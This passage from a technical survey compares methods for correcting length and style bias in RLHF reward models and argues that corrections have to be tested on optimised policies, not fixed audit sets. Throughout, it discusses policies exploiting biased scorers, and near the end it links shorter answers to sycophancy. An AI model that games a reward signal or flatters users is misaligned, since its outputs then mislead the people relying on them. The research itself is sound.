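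Other methods train the reward model to be neutral about length. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, train an ordinary reward model, then train a small network to predict its scores from length alone. They then train the reward model to keep predicting people's choices while making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two models, so the small network can find any remaining length preference.

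The small network learned a curve in which scores rose steeply with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly among the longest. A correction that subtracts the same number of points for every extra word would therefore overcorrect long responses.

In the test data, the preferred response was the longer one in 58% of pairs. The correction lowered accuracy on those pairs, raised it on the others and slightly lowered it overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that the model lost a shortcut rather than an ability, because a rule that always picked the longer response would score 100% on those same pairs. That is right if length was irrelevant in them, but if some were requests for plans, the correction also removed useful information. Grouping the pairs by domain, instead of by which response was longer, would help to show whether it did.

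### Letting the prompt set the weight

The adaptive method of Bu and colleagues gives one language model three output layers: a quality score q, a length score l and a weight g that depends only on the prompt. The final score is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + g(x) · l(x, y)

A scorer needs an interaction like the product g(x) · l(x, y) for its slope to vary between domains. During training, one penalty discourages q from correlating with length and encourages l to correlate with it. Another keeps the weights of q and l close to perpendicular, so that the two layers measure different things. The extra layers slow scoring by only 0.75%.

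The adaptive model was wrong on 30% of the pairs where people chose the longer answer and 47% of the pairs where they chose the shorter one. Both figures fall between those of the standard model and Odin. The researchers then trained policies with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the policies' answers with those of the policy trained on the standard model. The "balanced data" method evens out length in the training pairs.

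| Reward model | Average length of the policy's answers | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 261 | – | – | – |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Odin | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

On queries where longer answers had been preferred, the adaptive policy won 40% of the time and lost 30%. On queries where shorter answers had been preferred, it won 34% and lost 26%. Odin's policy did worse than the standard one in the first group and better in the second, as one would expect from removing the effect of length uniformly.

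These results are stronger evidence for adjusting the size of the length effect than for reversing its sign. The formula allows g to be negative, but Bu and colleagues do not report whether it ever was, and none of their four Reddit forums required a negative weight.

A prompt-dependent score also requires a model that uses the prompt, and some reward models barely do. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced each prompt in a test set with a random one. Six ordinary reward models still made the same choice in 85% to 90% of pairs.

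Their remedy is to compare two prompts for the same response, instead of two responses to the same prompt:

1. Take a preferred response of, say, 120 words. Add "in 50 words or less" to a copy of its prompt, so that the response breaks the limit. Label the response as better under the original prompt.
2. Take a rejected response of 80 words. Add "in 100 words or less" to a copy of its prompt, so that the response meets the limit. Label the response as better under the new prompt.
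3. Train on these comparisons together with the original preference pairs, using the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

In ordinary training, any term that depends only on the prompt cancels. Here the response is the same on both sides, so any general bonus for its length cancels instead. The interaction between prompt and response remains, but so does any term that depends only on the prompt. A model could therefore succeed in step 1 by giving lower scores to every prompt with a length limit. Step 2 prevents this because there the limit should raise the score. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind of comparison, accuracy on length instructions was only 33% to 46%, worse than guessing.

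With both kinds, the models chose the better response in 70% to 73% of pairs in a test set built so that length didn't help. Ordinary reward models did so in 54% to 61% of pairs, and Odin in 56% to 68%. A small policy trained with the 7-billion-parameter version wrote answers less than half as long as those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. An LLM judge preferred the first policy's answers to a fixed comparison model's 49% of the time, compared with 40% for the second policy's.

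The method roughly doubles the number of training pairs, and the researchers tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its prompts also state the length limit outright, so it remains to be tested whether the training transfers to prompts that only imply a short answer is best, such as a question about a turkey's temperature. A developer could write similar comparisons for hedging, with a prompt that states whether the patient can reach a doctor.

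### Rubrics written for each prompt

A rubric written for one prompt can specify whether a feature should count for or against a response. A criterion for the turkey's temperature might be "gives the number first", and one for the dinner plan might be "explains when to start thawing". The first favours a short answer and the second a fuller one, though neither mentions length.

Srivastava and colleagues use this idea to create training pairs. A language model reads a question with its answers and lists the attributes that determine quality, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute, and the label favours the better version. They keep the pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence, and add the tied pairs with unrelated questions. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4% compared with other training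 methods, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning.

These gains don't show that the rubrics handle a reversing feature correctly, because the benchmark doesn't measure slopes by domain. The approach also depends on the model that writes the rubrics. If that model is biased toward certainty in every medical answer, its rubrics will have the same bias.

Developers can also put a rubric in an LLM judge's prompt, which requires no access to the judge's weights. Pitis and colleagues' results suggest that scorers can follow a stated criterion well, though less reliably when it conflicts with a strong general preference. But the rubric has to vary with the prompt so that the judge can treat trivia and diagnosis differently.

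### Changing the labels or the weight of each pair

Sometimes the training labels are wrong. On Arena, visitors voted against models that correctly refused toxic requests. Movva and colleagues ranked the Arena pairs by how strongly they showed this pattern, swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

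Swapping labels replaces the voters' standard with the developer's, which is appropriate if the developer is sure the votes were wrong. It would be a mistake if both sets of labels are right. For example, if readers really do want longer plans and shorter factual answers, swapping one set to match the other would erase a real difference in what they want.

*Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, keeps every label and changes how much each pair counts in training. Its central quantity is a pair's susceptibility, which is how much the model's loss on a benchmark would change if that pair had slightly more weight. *Patterning in Practice* uses it as follows:

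1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Sample many slightly different settings of its parameters, close to the trained ones.
3. For each training pair, check whether the settings that fit it better also do better on the benchmark. If they do, giving the pair more weight should improve the benchmark result.
4. Choose a target, such as better accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and worse accuracy on the Easy ones, and solve for the weights that should produce it.
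5. Train a new model on the reweighted data.

One version had three targets, one for each difficulty level. The other had fifteen, one for each difficulty level in each of five domains. The table shows accuracy for a 9-billion-parameter reward model. The style slope is Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
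| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| Style slope | +45 | +17 | +29 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The version with three targets reduced the reliance on style most, but its accuracy collapsed on harmless prompts that sound alarming. Because each weight belongs to a particular training pair, the researchers could trace most of this collapse to a small class of pairs, which they confirmed with an experiment that left those pairs out. They then used the finding to design the version with fifteen targets.

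That version raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points. The targets came from RM-Bench, not RewardBench 2, so the gain may partly reflect fitting to one benchmark.

The method is promising for sign reversals because it allows a separate target for each domain. In principle, a developer could ask for a positive length slope on plans and a negative one on facts. RM-Bench can't test this because its correct slope is zero everywhere. The method requires two training runs with sampling between them, although weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model worked on smaller and larger models of the same family, and less well on a Llama model.

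### Why a fixed audit set is not enough

The evidence for most of these methods is a better score on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature or overshoots. The proof covers ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them. It holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set.

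A policy's writing after training depends on both the scorer and how the policy wrote before training. A fixed audit set may contain no information about that earlier writing. The proof keeps the audit responses, the scorer, the correction and the true quality the same, and changes only the starting policy. Every audit score stays the same, but the result of training changes.

The proof uses a simple case in which the features of the starting policy's responses follow a normal distribution and the score is a weighted sum of those features. Suppose the scorer gives g points for each unit of length. In this case, removing those points changes the trained policy's average for any other feature by

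−g × (covariance of length with that feature) / β

The covariance, a measure of how two features vary together, is calculated from the starting policy's responses. Suppose that policy's shorter answers tend to sound more confident, with a covariance of −0.2 between length and confidence. If g is 1 and β is 0.5, removing the length bonus raises average confidence by 0.4. If the covariance is zero, average confidence doesn't change. The same rule applies to true quality, so removing the bonus can affect quality differently for each of four starting policies.

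| Length and quality in the starting policy | Length and confidence in the starting policy | Result of removing the length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Longer answers are worse | Unrelated | Success: quality rises and confidence stays the same |
| Longer answers are worse | Related | Quality rises, but confidence shifts too |
| Longer answers are better | Related | Bias substitution: quality falls and confidence shifts |
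| Longer answers are better | Unrelated | Overcorrection: quality falls and confidence stays the same |

The theorem compares starting policies, but the formula suggests that a single policy could also get different results in different domains. If its longer answers are worse on factual questions but better on planning tasks, the same removal would improve its factual answers and harm its plans.

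The theorem shows that such starting policies are possible, but not how common they are. One of the re-tests by Lamparth and colleagues suggests that the problem also occurs in practice. On general requests, subtracting the overall length trend from the scores of five reward models cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same request, the four newer models then tended to give shorter answers higher scores, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before.

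Ranking accuracy does not detect changes in scale either. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training as much as halving β. In the turkey example, if a correction for some other feature also doubled the scores, the share of answers with the thawing paragraph would rise from 35% to 73% at β = 0.5.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, none of which has enough reported evidence to establish that it worked. For five, quality fell in at least one setting, though sometimes the drop appeared only when they retested the method. For another twelve, the published results show better responses from the optimised policy but don't track changes in a stated list of other features. The results for the remaining thirteen don't include any measure of the policy's quality.

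### Testing the optimised policy

Developers can check a correction by optimising one policy with the original scorer and another with the corrected one, then comparing what the two policies write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that measuring the change in true quality and in every other feature that should not affect the score is enough to tell the possible outcomes apart. Best-of-N can replace a full training run, which reduces the compute enough for most developers to run the test. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies from different model families.

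They also recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, because these features are often linked. Eight models gave 14,375 responses to Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, and the responses that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A correction that favours short answers could therefore increase sycophancy. In their own experiment with a length penalty, confidence shifted but sycophancy did not change significantly, so a developer can't assume which feature a correction will change.

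When a feature's meaning reverses between domains, whether a change in that feature is an improvement depends on the domain. More hedging may improve medical answers but make trivia answers worse, so the developer should compare each change with the target slope for that domain. The test covers only the features on the list.

If quality falls and no tracked feature shifts, the developer can repeat the test with weaker corrections. An improvement at half strength would suggest that the full correction went too far. If quality falls at every strength, the feature being corrected was probably useful in that domain, and the developer should make its influence depend on the prompt.

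A full check of a correction would go in this order:

1. Choose one domain with a known target slope and keep its data out of the correction.
2. Measure the scorer slope in every domain before and after the correction, using counterfactual pairs made from the policy's own responses. Each slope should move towards its own target, even if the average slope doesn't move towards zero.
3. Compare the spread of scores before and after. If it has changed, rescale the corrected scores so that the same β has the same effect.
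4. Optimise at least two starting policies with each version of the scorer, using best-of-N or a short training run.
5. Compare the outputs on features that the correction did not target, separately for each domain. Include length, confidence, hedging and agreement with the user, and sample several responses per prompt to see whether they have become more alike.
6. Check correctness with an answer key, or have experts or the intended readers judge quality where there is no key. Count a clear fall in any domain as a failure there, even if the overall average has risen.
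7. Repeat these comparisons in the domain set aside at the start. After removal, its scorer slope should be close to zero. After a prompt-dependent correction, the slope should have the same sign as the target. If it doesn't, the scorer needs data from each new domain before anyone relies on it there.
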